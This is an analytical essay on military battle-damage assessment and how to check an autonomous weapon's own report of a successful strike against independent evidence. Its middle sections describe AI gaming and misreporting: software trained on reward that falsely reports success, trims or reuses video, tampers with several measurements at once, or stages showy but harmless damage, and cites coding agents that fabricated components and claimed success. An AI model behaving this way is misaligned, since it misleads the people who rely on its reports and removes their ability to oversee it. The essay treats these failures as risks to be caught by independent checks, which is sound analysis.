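# Independent evidence in battle-damage assessment: checking a weapon's own report of success

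## What battle-damage assessment is and why a weapon's own report is doubtful

Battle-damage assessment (BDA) is a military's estimate of what a strike did to a target, its function and the wider system it belongs to. Intelligence staff make the estimate from whatever evidence reaches them: satellite images, intercepted communications, accounts from pilots and people on the ground, and often video from the weapon itself.

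Suppose a reusable drone drops a guided bomb through the turbine hall roof of a coal-fired power station with four 200-megawatt generating units, then circles and films the result. American doctrine divides the damage assessment into three phases.

Phase 1, physical damage assessment, covers what the bomb broke: a hole in the roof, a fallen wall, one turbine knocked off its mountings. Phase 2, functional damage assessment, covers what the power station can still do. Three units may be delivering 600 megawatts again by evening, or a fragment may have cut the cables to the switchyard, where power leaves the site. In that case, a building that looks nearly whole supplies no power. Phase 3, target-system assessment, covers what the whole grid can still do, which is usually what the attacker cared about.

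Kyiv shows how much a Phase 3 assessment can differ from a Phase 1 assessment. By November 2026, Russian strikes had gutted the city's own power plants, but the capital of three million people still drew electricity from nuclear stations 200 miles away (Bellini, 2026, *Kyiv's power now travels 200 miles, and Russia knows the weak point*). An assessor who looked only at the plants would correctly record one successful strike after another but wrongly conclude that Kyiv had no power.

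Evidence about function is often found some distance from the target. A damage indicator is a measurable sign of damage or lost function. A running backup generator is a good one because it starts when the normal supply fails. In June 2026 a strike hit a substation that feeds the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, then reported that the plant was relying on emergency diesel generators to cool its six shut-down reactors, according to the AFP story in Space War's *Strike cuts power to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuke plant*. This showed, without video from the weapon, that the substation had stopped supplying the plant.

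Such signs still need careful reading. The plant lost all off-site power for more than twelve hours in November 2026, and four generators started. *"Nuclear safety" warning as strikes cause Chernobyl power reductions* (Cook, 2026) reports that the number later fell to two, to save fuel. Someone counting exhaust plumes from above might have concluded that half the supply was back. Generators around Chernobyl also started that month when the grid dipped after months of attacks. A generator starting under those conditions is evidence of a weak grid, but it does not show which strike weakened it.

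### What the assessment decides

Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* describes the choice in the field as whether to "strike again, or move on". The formal advice on that choice is called the re-attack recommendation. If the target is a power station, a false report of success leaves it running, and a ground attack timed for a blackout goes ahead against an enemy whose radars still have power. A false report of failure leads to a second flight through air defences and a second bomb, which puts the people who live nearby at risk again.

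At higher levels, officials use individual assessments to support the claim that a campaign has met its objective. Hours after American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, President Trump declared that they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. According to Just Security, a leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which the agency held with low confidence, judged that the most heavily fortified sites were structurally intact and that the enriched uranium had been moved. The uranium matters more than the buildings here, because destroying an empty hall completely would have earned a perfect Phase 1 score without meeting the objective.

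BDA is one part of what the US military calls combat assessment, along with munitions effectiveness assessment, collateral damage assessment and the re-attack recommendation. Munitions effectiveness assessment concerns whether the weapon and its delivery worked as planned, for instance whether the fuze fired at the right depth. Collateral damage assessment concerns harm to people and property other than the target. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course in which officers learn all four parts. They spend two hours assessing physical and functional damage to an electric power station and three hours on a separate exercise for Phase 3.

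The course teaches from an instruction titled *Methodology for Combat Assessment*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff list in an edition of July 2021. Physical damage runs on a scale from no damage through light, moderate and severe to destroyed. The assessor then attaches one of three confidence labels to the call:

| Label | Assessor's confidence that the call is right |
|---|---|
| CONFIRMED | 95 percent or more |
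| PROBABLE | 50 to 94 percent |
| POSSIBLE | under 50 percent |

The label gives the assessor's confidence in the call, not the severity of the damage, so "moderate damage, CONFIRMED" is a firmer statement than "destroyed, POSSIBLE". PROBABLE covers a very wide range, from 50 percent to near certainty. POSSIBLE calls can mislead when they are added up. If an assessor gives each of ten turbines a 30 percent chance of having been destroyed, the best estimate is three destroyed, but a briefing slide that lists "ten possible kills" makes it easy for the audience to remember all ten as destroyed.

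### Why reward makes the weapon's report worse

A self-report is any evidence of success that the weapon produces, selects or transmits, including its own video. Self-reports were weak evidence even before weapons used learning software. The camera on a one-way attack drone, for example, stops when the damage begins, so its last frame shows the approach but not the result. That limitation is unrelated to how anyone scores the mission, whereas software that developers have trained on rewards for completed missions may make errors that favor reporting success.

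Reinforcement learning, a common way to train such software, runs the system through many attempts, scores each one, and adjusts the software so that behaviour that came before high scores becomes more frequent. The score can only be based on a measurement of destruction, not on destruction itself. If the weapon supplies that measurement, its score rises when it destroys more targets, but also when it reports success more often on targets that survived. Training reinforces whichever change comes more easily, so false reports can become more frequent without any intention to deceive.

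Some invented numbers give the size of the effect. Say the weapon destroys 60 percent of its targets, and reports success after 95 percent of its real successes and after 5 percent of its failures. The share of missions with a success report is then

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59,

and 0.57 of that 0.59 is true. A success report is right about 97 percent of the time, good enough for CONFIRMED. Now let the rate of false reports after failures climb from 5 to 60 percent while the aim stays as it was. Reported success rises to 0.57 + 0.24 = 0.81, and only 70 percent of the success reports are true, which is PROBABLE at best. To reach the same 81 percent with the old rate of false reports, the weapon would have to destroy 84 percent of its targets. A commander who sees only the reported rate cannot tell these two improvements apart.

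Designers can remove much of the problem by training the weapon in simulation, where the program tracks whether the power station is still standing, and basing the reward on that. But "destroyed" in a simulator is also a rule that somebody wrote, perhaps "any hit within five metres of a turbine", and software can learn to satisfy the rule without doing the damage. Real missions have no built-in record of the target's true state. Freezing the software before deployment stops the weapon from learning in the field, but people still choose between versions of it, and if they keep the one with the best reported record, they are again rewarding reported success rather than actual damage.

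AI researchers call the general problem reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artifacts rather than improving the intended outcome. It occurs readily in software. For example, coding agents in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) fabricated missing components and reported success.

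### Honest error, measurement tampering and staging

A success report from the power station can be false, or close to worthless, for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Honest error is the oldest reason a weapon's report may be wrong. Smoke hides the turbines, or the bomb hits the hall next door, and the drone's software classifies the picture as a hit because it looks like one. In 2003, American commanders believed a missile had killed Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official known as "Chemical Ali", but months later he was alive and in custody. Decoys also cause honest errors. If an inflatable transformer fools the drone, the report is wrong, but the drone's software did nothing to falsify it. Better sensors and a second look after the smoke clears will catch a good share of these mistakes.

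Measurement tampering means changing the evidence of success without achieving the success. A drone that failed to stop a power plant's turbines might transmit twelve seconds of video that end at the fireball, leaving out the next half-minute, in which steam still rises from the cooling towers. Or it might send footage from an earlier strike. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes an AI system manipulating several measurements at once to create the illusion of good results. This matters for BDA because when the drone's video, impact sensor and flight log all agree, an assessor may feel that three sources have confirmed the strike, although one system controls all three. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats interference with sensors or data collection as a particular concern for systems that act in the physical world,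 and distinguishes it from reward tampering, in which the system alters the scoring itself. The distinction matters little to an assessor, because a doctored mission log misleads in the same way as a doctored video.

Staging means changing the real scene so that an honest observer reports a success that did not happen or has little worth. Coal plants, for example, keep tanks of oil to start their boilers. Suppose the drone bombs the tanks. Black smoke covers the site, the operators shut down all four units as a precaution, a satellite records a large fire, and part of the city loses power. By the next afternoon the station is back at full output. Every sensor worked, every analyst was honest, and a camera outside the weapon's control would have recorded the same smoke. If the software was rewarded in past missions whenever a big fire appeared, training could have taught it to target the tanks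 instead of the turbines, which are harder to hit.

In practice, honest error and tampering can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a damage classifier has drifted towards calling everything a hit because it was rewarded for reporting hits. It has altered no image, and any single wrong call looks like an ordinary mistake. Its errors over many missions are more revealing. If the reward has not biased the classifier, it should also miss some real hits, and its false hits should not increase when the reward for a hit goes up. This test is imperfect, because people under pressure also err in a convenient direction. Just Security describes an institutional temptation to declare success early and often, from Vietnam body counts to the campaign against Islamic State.

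### What counts as an outside source

The remedy for measurement tampering is evidence from an outside source, meaning one whose sensor, tasking, transmission and interpretation the assessed weapon cannot influence.

A satellite passing over the power station meets the condition on the sensor. It fails the condition on tasking, the decision about where and when to look, if its operators aim it at the impact point the drone reported, because a false position would lead them to photograph the wrong building. A second drone fails the condition on transmission if it relays its pictures through the first. The condition on interpretation is the easiest to overlook. If an analyst watches the weapon's video of the strike before opening the satellite image, the video has already led the analyst to expect rubble.

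An outside source can still be wrong. In Syria, coalition teams working from overhead imagery often underestimated civilian casualties. Local people later reported many deaths, and the military's own reviews confirmed some of them. Using a source independent of the weapon removes one cause of error, but cloud and collapsed roofs can still block the view, and analysts can still guess wrong.

### The public record so far

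No fielded weapon is publicly known to have faked its own damage report. The story people are most likely to remember came from US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who in 2023 described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked the operator who withheld permission (as relayed by Ubergizmo, 2023). The story did not involve a damage report, and by virtually all accounts the simulation never took place (War on the Rocks).

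The lack of recorded cases is weak reassurance, because armies seldom publish the comparisons that would expose a false report, and a fake that worked would be recorded as a success. The weapons are also new. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, drones with autonomous features now fly in combat in Ukraine every day. The report attributes more than 1,000 combat flights to one model, the Bumblebee, but that figure comes from the manufacturer's pamphlet and doesn't show how many targets the drones destroyed.

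One reported Ukrainian test used an outside check. According to the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a team sent ten fully autonomous drones to the front in 2024, with no data link and no video. The drones could not report their results, so people flew other drones over the area afterwards. Tom's Hardware reports that they concluded the dead and destroyed included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy alone. Even if the account is accurate, a survey made afterwards cannot establish which of the ten drones hit the truck. It also cannot establish whether the truck was already a wreck when they arrived, unless someone had photographed the same ground beforehand.

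## What the rules require at each phase

American analysts work from *Methodology for Combat Assessment*, the Joint Chiefs' instruction that sets the damage scale and the three confidence labels. The Joint Chiefs amended the July 2021 edition with a notice in September 2024, and the Joint Targeting School still taught from the instruction in 2026. Under this procedure, an assessment can advance quite far on a weapon's own report, without independent proof of the strike.

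| Step | Who usually makes the call | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of damage indicators | Intelligence staff, before the strike | Knowledge of the target and how it works |
| Weapon hit assessment | The unit that made the strike | Crew reports, video, weapon data |
| Phase 1, physical damage | Intelligence analysts | Often a single source |
| Estimated damage assessment | Intelligence analysts, if no post-strike intelligence is available | The weapon's known reliability |
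| Phase 2, functional damage | Intelligence analysts | All available sources |
| Phase 3, target system | Normally national agencies | All available sources |

### Before the strike

Combat assessment is the last of the six phases in the American targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) gave the phase that name; earlier doctrine called it "assessment". But the work has to begin before anyone drops a bomb, because analysts need an earlier measurement to measure a change.

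Intelligence staff therefore choose the damage indicators in advance and request collection, that is, they ask for a satellite, aircraft or listening post to observe a certain place at a certain time. The school teaches officers which indicators suit which targets and has separate lessons on bunkers, buildings, electric power, fuel, transport routes, ground forces and ships. For the coal-fired station in the earlier example, the staff might ask for a picture of the turbine hall roof, a heat image of the cooling towers and a night image of the districts the station supplies, each taken before and after the strike.

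The instruction's power-station example relies on the sign already seen at Zaporizhzhia, which is backup generators starting at the places the station normally feeds. Grid frequency is another distant indicator. All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, at 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country. When a large station suddenly drops out, the rest slow a little until their controls respond, and an instrument plugged into a wall socket hundreds of miles away records the dip. On a hypothetical grid that slows by 0.1 cycles a second for every 800 megawatts it suddenly loses, the dip would be 0.1 cycles a second if the bomb stopped all four units of an 800-megawatt station, and 0.025 if it stopped only one. The drone's software cannot alter that reading, but the reading does not show why the units stopped.

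Choosing indicators early fixes the standard of success before anyone knows the result. If the staff have written down that the strike succeeds only if the station delivers less than 200 megawatts the next day, nobody can later count the hole in the roof as success. Choosing early also keeps a false drone report from misdirecting the outside source. If the satellite request uses the station's coordinates, taken from a map the week before, the satellite will photograph the station even if the drone later reports the wrong impact point.

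That protection disappears when the weapon finds its own targets. If a drone patrols an area looking for mobile radars, nobody can tell the satellite operators beforehand where a target will be. The drone's report is the first information anyone has about where the radar was, so the later search for evidence starts from the location in that report. A unit that uses such drones can photograph the whole patrol area before launch, but that requires far more imagery than photographing a single building.

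### The striking unit reports first

The weapon hit assessment follows the strike and gives the first estimate of impact and damage. The striking unit usually provides it because no one else knows as much that early.

A hit doesn't always cause the intended damage. A bomb can strike a turbine hall and fail to explode, or explode as designed against a wall with nothing important behind it. The Joint Targeting School teaches three weapon hit indicators in its lesson on munitions effectiveness and covers physical damage in a separate lesson. A report of a hit covers only the bomb, so someone still has to check whether the turbine was damaged.

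The striking unit that the Joint Chiefs ask for this report may include several people. The pilot watched the explosion, a second crew member may have guided the bomb, and a wingman may have seen the smoke from another angle. They can all overstate the damage, but they can also contradict one another, and an intelligence officer can question them separately.

The people who launch an autonomous drone may see nothing of the strike themselves and only later receive a message and a video clip from the drone. If they copy that message onto the usual form and send it up, the form looks the same as one from a bomber squadron. The analyst who receives it may think a person vouches for the hit, when the unit has only passed on the software's classification. A simple remedy is to record on the form whether any person observed the impact, and through which sensor.

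### Phase 1 can rest on one source

Phase 1 assessments of physical damage often rest on a single source, which is reasonable for many strikes. One sharp satellite image of a collapsed bridge is enough to establish the physical damage, and a second image from a different satellite would add little. The problem is that the single source can also be the weapon's own video.

The confidence label then depends on two things: how well the analyst reads the pictures, and whether the pictures show what they appear to show. Suppose the analyst watches the drone's video and is 98 percent sure that it shows a wrecked turbine. Taken alone, that earns CONFIRMED. Now allow a one-in-ten chance that the footage comes from an earlier strike. If it does, it is no evidence about this turbine, and the analyst has to fall back on the drone's usual success rate, which was 60 percent in the earlier example. The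 chance that the turbine is wrecked becomes

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.94,

which is PROBABLE. If the drone sends old footage only after it has missed, the second term is zero and the figure falls to 88 percent. The picture is as clear as before. The label changes because of a doubt about where the picture came from, and an analyst who never considers that doubt will write CONFIRMED.

One rule in the instruction does guard against an unsupported mission report. It covers airbursts, which are explosions set off above the ground to spread fragments over a wide area. Airbursts suit targets such as radar antennas and parked vehicles. They leave no crater, and a radar may look undamaged from overhead even if fragments have cut its cables. If the mission reports an airburst that appears on neither imagery nor cockpit video, the analyst should consider the airburst only POSSIBLE.

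So the word of the people who made the strike is not enough to lift the restriction, but cockpit video is, even though the striking aircraft records it. This makes sense for a crewed aircraft, because a pilot who mistakes a flash on the ground for an airburst has no control over what the camera recorded. On an autonomous drone, the same computer may write the mission report and choose which part of the video to send. The analyst would then be checking one output of the software against another. To keep the protection the rule gave with crewed aircraft, a unit would have to accept the drone's video only if a recorder outside the software's control had stored all of it.

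### What happens when nobody can look

When no post-strike intelligence is available, the instruction allows an estimated damage assessment based on the weapon's known reliability. This may happen because cloud covers the power station for a week, or because every suitable satellite is needed for more urgent work.

With invented figures the reasoning goes like this. Of the bombs that drones of this type release, 95 percent explode properly. Of those, 80 percent land close enough to the aim point. A bomb that does both wrecks a turbine 80 percent of the time. The chance that this strike wrecked its turbine is

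0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.61.

On the ordinary scale, 61 percent would be PROBABLE. An estimated damage assessment is nevertheless labeled POSSIBLE, which keeps a strike that nobody observed from looking as well supported as one that somebody did. But an analyst who has studied a clear image and thinks the turbine probably survived also writes "destroyed, POSSIBLE", just like one who has seen no image and thinks the turbine was probably wrecked. A commander who reads only the label cannot tell these cases apart, so the report should state in words that the assessment is an estimate.

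The instruction also provides for barring these estimates where an error would be too serious, such as for targets connected with weapons of mass destruction. If the bomb was meant for a store of nerve agent, a 61 percent chance of success leaves a 39 percent chance that the enemy can still use it. For other targets, a commander may accept the estimate as final, so doctrine does not always require independent confirmation. In that case, the military ends its assessment of the strike without any observation of the result, from the weapon or any other source.

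An estimate of this kind can be safer from measurement tampering than a Phase 1 call based on the drone's video. It uses a reliability figure that engineers worked out before the mission on a test range, where they inspected the targets up close, and a drone that doctors its mission video does not change that figure. But the estimate still assumes that the drone reached the station and released its bomb, and the drone's own log may be the only evidence of that.

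The estimate therefore depends heavily on where the reliability figure comes from. In the earlier example, a drone destroyed 60 percent of its targets but reported success on 81 percent of its missions. Staff who calculate reliability from mission reports will start from 81 percent, so past false reports will inflate their estimates even for strikes where the drone sends no report.

Reliability figures can become more inflated over time if staff count estimated strikes as successes. Say the drone flies 100 more missions and half of them return no post-strike intelligence. The commander accepts the estimates for those 50 as final, and a clerk records them all as successes. The other 50 missions bring in about 40 success reports, so the record shows about 90 successes in 100 missions. The next estimate then starts from 90 percent, although the drone still destroys only 60 percent of its targets.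 Nobody has lied, but the clerk dropped the label that marked those 50 as estimates, and the staff counted their own guesses as results. Staff can prevent this by calculating reliability only from strikes where someone inspected the target by means other than the drone's own report.

### Phase 2 and the spare generators

The instruction calls for all-source evidence in the Phase 2 functional assessment, meaning any relevant intelligence available, however it was collected. The Joint Targeting School teaches how each of seven major intelligence disciplines can support this assessment. The disciplines include imagery, intercepted signals and accounts from people.

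The instruction's generator example shows why a picture of the damage is not enough to judge whether a site still works. If a site has only one generator and the attacker destroys it, the site loses power, and the physical and functional calls agree. If the site also has two backup generators in places the attacker does not know, the attacker may destroy the same generator and have the same excellent picture of the wreck. The physical call is still "destroyed, CONFIRMED", but the site may be running normally.

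How far the functional call should drop depends on the backups. If each one starts 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, then both fail only 4 percent of the time:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04.

An analyst who is certain that the backups exist should put the chance of a blackout at 4 percent. One who thinks it equally likely that they don't exist should put it at

0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.52.

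That counts as PROBABLE by two percentage points. If both backups draw from a single fuel tank that the bomb also set on fire, they will fail together and the figure will rise again. Footage of the wrecked generator can't settle any of this, even if the weapon's report is accurate. The analyst needs evidence of whether the site still functions, such as radio transmissions or continued fuel deliveries.

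All-source evidence makes tampering harder but does not rule it out. A drone that can cut its own video cannot stop radio transmissions from the target. However, "all-source" describes how widely an analyst searches, and a wide search may still find little. At a remote site in bad weather, the only sources may be the drone's video, the striking unit's written summary of it, and a map marked from that summary. An assessment based on these three is formally all-source, even though all its evidence came from the drone.

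A functional damage assessment also usually goes out of date faster than a physical one. A turbine knocked off its mountings will still be off them tomorrow, but an engineer may reconnect the switchyard tonight. An indicator read an hour after the strike is therefore weak evidence of whether the target will be working the next day, and the report should give the time of the reading along with the result.

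### Phase 3 and the false report that changes the answer

National agencies normally complete Phase 3, because judging a whole power grid or air-defence network requires specialists and data that a field headquarters rarely has. The school also teaches officers about federated support, in which intelligence organisations elsewhere do part of the work. In its Phase 3 exercise, students assess the function of an entire target system, recommend re-attacks and write requests for missing information.

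The agency's distance from the strike is valuable because its analysts did not fly the mission, have no stake in the drone's record and can often consult sources that the striking unit has never seen. But according to the school, the higher-level assessment is built on the Phase 1 and Phase 2 reports, so an error in them can carry over into the agency's work.

One false report can make the assessment of a whole attack wrong. Suppose a region needs 3,000 megawatts and has five power stations that can supply 800 each. Two drones each report knocking out a station. If both reports are true, 2,400 megawatts remain and the region is 600 short, so the operators have to cut off some customers. If one report is false, 3,200 megawatts remain and there is no shortage, even though half of the success reports were true. An agency that only adds up the Phase 1 reports will then wrongly announce a blackout,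 but a night image of the region would show that the lights are still on.

Phase 3 is thus the best chance of catching a false report, but it usually comes last, so outside evidence tends to arrive after the decisions for which it matters most. The order of work makes sense because simple questions can be answered sooner than hard ones. But a commander may have to decide on a re-attack while the drone's video is still the only evidence, especially in a large campaign, when time is short. By the time the agency finds that the second station is still running, the ground attack that depended on the blackout may have begun.

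### Whether doctrine requires independence

Two features of the procedure do create some independence. First, intelligence staff lead on assessing damage to the target, while operations staff, who planned and flew the strike, lead on assessing how well the weapon performed. Both contribute to the re-attack recommendation, so the people who made the strike are not the only judges of its success. Second, Phase 1 uses single-source evidence, while Phases 2 and 3 use all-source evidence.

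Neither feature requires evidence that the weapon cannot influence, and neither do any of the steps above. The striking unit may report its own hit, a single source may support a Phase 1 call, and a commander may accept an estimate not based on any observation. The airburst rule comes closest, but the striking aircraft's own video satisfies it. Dividing the work between staffs separates the people involved, but an intelligence analyst with no loyalty to the drone unit may still be looking at the drone's pictures.

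Officers do not seem to learn such a test in training either. The Joint Targeting School lists objectives for every lesson in its 2026 course, and none includes checking whether the weapon being assessed could have influenced the evidence. In the exercises, students work from information provided by their instructors. That is a sensible way to teach the method in five days, but it gives them little practice asking where the information came from.

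The same limit applies in a coalition. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is a common doctrine that member nations have formally agreed to use. Under it, one country can make a strike and another can assess it. The second country's analysts have less reason to flatter the first country's crews, which may reduce wishful readings. But if the first country sends them only a twelve-second clip, a doctored clip could fool them as easily as anyone else.

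The lack of a rule requiring independent evidence is understandable, because armies developed these procedures around crews, who could exaggerate or make mistakes but could not easily alter the aircraft's film on the way home. Such a rule would have used time and satellite passes to guard against something that seldom happened. The case for it is much stronger when one piece of software selects the target, records the strike, reports the result and has been rewarded for success.

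A headquarters could extend the airburst rule in its own orders so that a call can be no higher than POSSIBLE if the only evidence of damage passed through the weapon being assessed. This rule would be easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it would discard information. Clear video of a turbine in pieces would get the same label as an unchecked estimate, and a commander might send a second aircraft against a station that is already in ruins. A less strict version keeps the analyst's label and adds the origin of the evidence, as in "destroyed, CONFIRMED, weapon video only". The commander can then accept that call for a fuel lorry and refuse it for a nerve-agent store. Both versions require someone to be able to tell which evidence passed through the weapon.

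## How to judge whether a source is independent

An assessor can tell whether evidence passed through the weapon by tracing it back from the screen to the scene of the strike. This means checking who owns the sensor, who tells it where and when to look, who carries the data, who or what interprets the data, and who keeps the record. A source is independent only if the weapon can't influence any of these.

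To apply the test, the assessor assumes that the drone missed the power station's turbines but reported a hit, then asks at each link whether the false report would change what reaches the assessor. It would, for instance, if a satellite were aimed at the coordinates the drone reported. If nobody knows the answer for a link, the assessor should assume that the weapon can influence it.

The record matters because most people who use an assessment see only a database entry that reads "destroyed", not the image behind it. If the drone's message can create that entry, the weapon has influenced the assessment before any analyst looks at an image. The weapon also influences the assessment if analysts later use the drone's log to decide which of two wrecked buildings was the target.

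Staff can repair some failures of independence by ordering a picture of the whole power station instead of the reported impact point, or by giving the image to an analyst who hasn't seen the drone's video. A failure at the sensor cannot be repaired after the flight, because if the drone's software discarded the half-minute that showed steam still rising, no copy of it exists.

The assessor also has to decide what counts as part of the weapon. A sensible boundary includes everything the same software controls, so a reusable drone that runs its own camera is part of the weapon, but a crewed aircraft that drops a guided bomb is not.

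The table applies the test to the usual sources, for a strike by an autonomous drone or missile. The waiting times are rough.

| Source | Links the weapon may influence | Phase 1: damage | Phase 2: function | Phase 3: wider system | Usual wait | Who else can corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile's own images | Sensor, tasking, transmission, often the record | Aim point | Almost nothing | Nothing | Seconds | The target, with decoys or jamming |
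| Launching aircraft's video | Few if crewed; possibly all if the aircraft is the drone | Impact, visible damage | Whether a vehicle stops | Nothing | Minutes to hours | The crew and their unit |
| Second drone, same unit | Often tasking, transmission and interpretation | Damage after smoke clears | Heat, movement | Little | Minutes to hours | The unit, the target |
| Separate reconnaissance aircraft | Sometimes tasking | Outer damage from several angles | Heat, traffic | Several sites in one flight | Hours to a day | The target |
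| Optical satellite | Sometimes tasking | Outer damage in clear weather | Smoke plumes, vehicles | City lights, on some satellites | Hours to days | The target, the satellite's owner |
| Radar satellite | Sometimes tasking | Collapse and changed ground, through cloud | Signs of repair or traffic | Changes at many sites | Hours to days | The target, the satellite's owner |
| Intercepted communications | Sometimes tasking or interpretation | Operators' own damage reports | Outages, silent radars | Disrupted command and supply | Minutes to weeks | The target, with false messages |
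| Human sources | Sometimes tasking, through leading questions | Damage indoors | Who was inside, whether machines run | Shortages, blackouts | Days to weeks | The source, the handler, local rulers |
| Ground inspection | Sometimes tasking or the record | Close examination | Tests of the machinery | Documents, interviews | Days to months | Whoever held the site first |

### Cameras that travel with the strike

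A missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose that finds the target, can send video of the approach. Some missiles also send a damage-indication image, a still picture from shortly before impact. Either can show that the missile was heading for a turbine hall rather than the office block beside it, but neither can show the effect of the missile's own warhead. If a second missile arrives five minutes later, its pictures may show what the first one did, although two missiles with the same software can misjudge a smoking roof in the same way.

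Video from a crewed launching aircraft can show the explosion and sometimes a change in function, such as a lorry that stops moving, but the aircraft usually has to leave before the smoke clears. Its crew cannot easily alter the film, but they choose when to record and they want the strike to have worked.

A second drone from the same unit can wait for the smoke to clear, but its pictures won't show whether it is an independent source. If the first drone sends the label "target destroyed" over the unit's network, the second drone's software may start from that label. The unit can easily prevent this by having a person fly the second drone by hand to coordinates from a map, recording all the video, and having someone who has not read the first drone's report watch it. The first drone then has no influence over the evidence, but the unit still does, which matters if its members gain from a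 good score.

### Aircraft and satellites from elsewhere

A reconnaissance aircraft from another unit can choose its angle and return later. With an infrared camera, it can also gather evidence of whether the target still works, though a single picture may mislead. A power station's boiler stays hot for many hours after it stops, so if the building is warm an hour after the strike, the station could be running or shut down. Two flights several hours apart would show whether the building is cooling. Air defences may keep the aircraft so far away that it can photograph the roof but not the switchyard.

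Optical satellites are safe from most air defences, but they need a gap in the clouds and, for ordinary pictures, daylight. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud and smoke. A flat roof and a heap of rubble return different echoes, so an analyst can compare passes from before and after the strike to see where the surface changed. Just Security says radar satellites can detect subtle changes to terrain or infrastructure, but that finding out whether an underground facility survived often takes weeks.

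A weapon cannot influence a third party's satellite, but the satellite's owner decides who may see the pictures. i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026) relays a report that Iran obtained Chinese satellite images of a base in Jordan from before and after its attack there. The American officials behind the claim did not allege that Beijing was directly involved. If they are right, Iran could check its strike against images that its weapon could not have altered, but it depended on someone else being willing to supply the next one.

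Governments can restrict the supply of satellite images. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relays *New York Times* reporting that the Trump administration pressed private satellite operators not to release detailed pictures of war zones, especially in the Middle East. The American military still has its own satellites, but journalists, aid groups and foreign governments have a harder time checking what it announces. A satellite image can therefore be fully independent of the weapon even though the side that fired it controls whether outsiders see the image.

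### Intercepted communications

Radio and telephone traffic is most useful in Phases 2 and 3. If the power station's control room asks the grid operator for emergency supply, that is direct evidence of lost output that no camera could provide. Across a whole system, intercepts and patterns of activity can reveal disrupted command networks and failing supply lines.

The weapon has little chance to influence evidence from a listening post that was already monitoring the right frequencies before the strike. The earlier monitoring also gives analysts a baseline. A radar that falls silent after an attack may have been destroyed, or its crew may have switched it off because they expect another missile. An hour of silence is significant if the crew normally transmits for ten minutes in every hour, but it means very little if they often stay silent for two days.

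The main weakness of intercepted conversations is that the speakers may be wrong, or may know that someone is listening. A junior officer who reports "everything is gone" may have seen one burning building. A senior officer may play down the damage to protect himself. After the June 2025 strikes on Iran, intercepted conversations suggested less damage than expected but did not settle the argument in Washington.

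### What human sources can see

A camera above a building can show that the roof fell in, but it often can't show who was under it. A fitter at a power station can hear whether the second turbine is running and may know whether the spare transformer has arrived. A neighbour may have seen a car leave the house ten minutes before the missile hit. Intelligence services get such information from agents, whom they recruit and can question repeatedly, and from witnesses, who may speak only once, perhaps to a journalist.

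In 2003, American commanders wrongly thought they had killed the Iraqi official Ali Hassan al-Majid. A picture of the ruined target would have looked much the same whether he had died there, escaped or never been there. To establish his death, assessors needed evidence about the man himself, such as an identifiable body or a witness who had seen him go in and not come out. Evidence that he was still giving orders after the strike would have shown that he had survived.

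The same gap appeared in later campaigns. American forces launched dozens of drone strikes in Iraq and Pakistan on intelligence that a key figure was "likely" present. Just Security writes that this was sometimes true and "just as often" was not. Taking that as half the time, and supposing that a collapsed building kills 80 percent of the people inside, the chance that a strike killed its intended victim is

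0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40.

A perfect satellite image of the collapsed building can make the assessment of the building CONFIRMED on the American scale, but the assessment of the person is still only POSSIBLE, which means it is less than 50 percent likely to be correct.

In Syria, coalition assessors lacked information about the civilians whose deaths local people reported. Drone footage routinely showed successful hits on Islamic State targets, and the assessors took the footage to show dead fighters. The military acknowledged some of the civilian deaths only years later, after pressure from journalists and non-governmental organisations, and eventually revised its casualty estimates substantially upward. Civilian deaths are part of collateral damage assessment, but the evidence had the same weakness as in the al-Majid case, because the assessors could see the building but not the people in it.

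Those Syrian witnesses were independent of the weapon at the sensor link because they relied on their own eyes. Much of the delay came afterwards, because the institution that kept the official record was slow to accept what they had seen. An outside source can be right for a long time before it changes an official assessment, as a more recent case from Yemen also shows. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, documented the 2025 American bombing campaign there strike by strike. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes how the Department of Defense accepted those deaths in a report to Congress that became public in August 2026.

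Reports from human sources need the same five questions as imagery, because they are not automatically better. Tasking is a common weak point. A handler who asks "Did the bomb destroy the turbines?" has passed the drone's claim to the source. Asking "What did you hear from the turbine hall on Tuesday?" gives less away. The weapon's report can also return indirectly as human testimony. Suppose the army shows the drone's video on television, a shopkeeper near the station repeats that the turbines are gone, and an agent reports what the shopkeeper told him. The file now appears to contain confirmation from the ground, but all of it comes from the drone's video. Asking each person how they know, and whether they saw the damage themselves, will catch many such cases.

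A source's motives can lead him to overstate or understate the damage. A resident who fears a second raid may exaggerate it so that the bombers stay away. A plant manager may tell his superiors that repairs are going well, and an agent who reads his memo will repeat the claim. Agents may want money or revenge, and people in territory held by an armed group may repeat what the group wants foreigners to hear. A report counts for more when the source would have preferred the opposite to be true. The informant who identified the target deserves particular caution, because his reputation, and perhaps his pay, depends on the strike having hit the right place.

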